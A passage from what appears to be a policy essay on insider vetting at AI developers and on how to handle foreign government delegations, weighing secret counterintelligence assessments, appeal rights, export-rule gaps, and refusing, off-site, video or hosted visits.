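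California law is an obstacle to vetting applicants. An employer there that pays an outside firm to investigate an applicant must describe the inquiry, get the applicant's written permission, and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that this could prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because an applicant should not see a counterintelligence assessment. A June 2026 presidential memorandum directs national security agencies to help willing AI companies with vetting. This may avoid the problem, because the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation. Just Security also suggests that Congress override the state rules for a few sensitive jobs.

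Grading people by access is sensible, but secret recommendations are harder to defend. At the invented rates above, about 20 of every 23 flags would be wrong. The real rates may be better, but an employee who can't see the assessment can't correct a mistaken identity or explain that a suspicious contact is a relative. Researchers with families in China would suffer most. If Congress lets the government keep these assessments secret, it should at least give employees an independent appeal.

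Just Security suggests building the plan around export rules, which restrict what foreign nationals may see. That would also leave a gap, because those rules don't restrict what American citizens, such as Wen Ho Lee and Peter Lee, may see. Vetting for the most sensitive jobs should cover everyone who holds them.

### Whether to refuse, move or host the visit

A developer could refuse all foreign delegations. This is easy and protects the building and everything on display. It makes the most sense when the visitors have little to offer, or when they come from a rival company or a military laboratory. But it doesn't stop staff from meeting the same people at conferences, where the company doesn't control the room or the guest list.

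A developer that refuses a visit can also lose useful information. A foreign institute may have found weaknesses in the developer's models that the developer missed. Its officials can explain what their government will require before the developer can sell a model there. They may also reveal how worried their government is about advanced AI, which was one of the things OpenAI's staff wanted to learn from Concordia AI.

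Meeting in a hotel keeps visitors from seeing the company's building, screens and security practices. It doesn't stop staff from revealing research plans or training methods in conversation, and the company has less control over who used the room beforehand. An off-site meeting is useful only if the company keeps the same agenda, briefing and debriefing it would use for an on-site visit. A good meeting room near the company's entrance provides most of the same protection.

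Visitors probably learn less from a video call than from a visit in person, because they see only what the company puts on the screen and meet only the employees who join. The Department of Energy exempts some remote exchanges on nonproliferation and counterterrorism from its access rules. On a call, however, the company can't tell who is off camera or whether someone is recording. Staff who suspect a recording will probably say less, which improves security but makes the conversation less useful.

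The ten officials could take part in most of the demonstration by video, watching the tests, sending prompts and reading the results without travelling. Video would work less well for a frank discussion of which tests had failed, or of what each side would do if a model behaved dangerously. A developer that only wants to show them the model should do so by video, but one that wants that discussion has a good reason to invite them for a day, with the controls described above.
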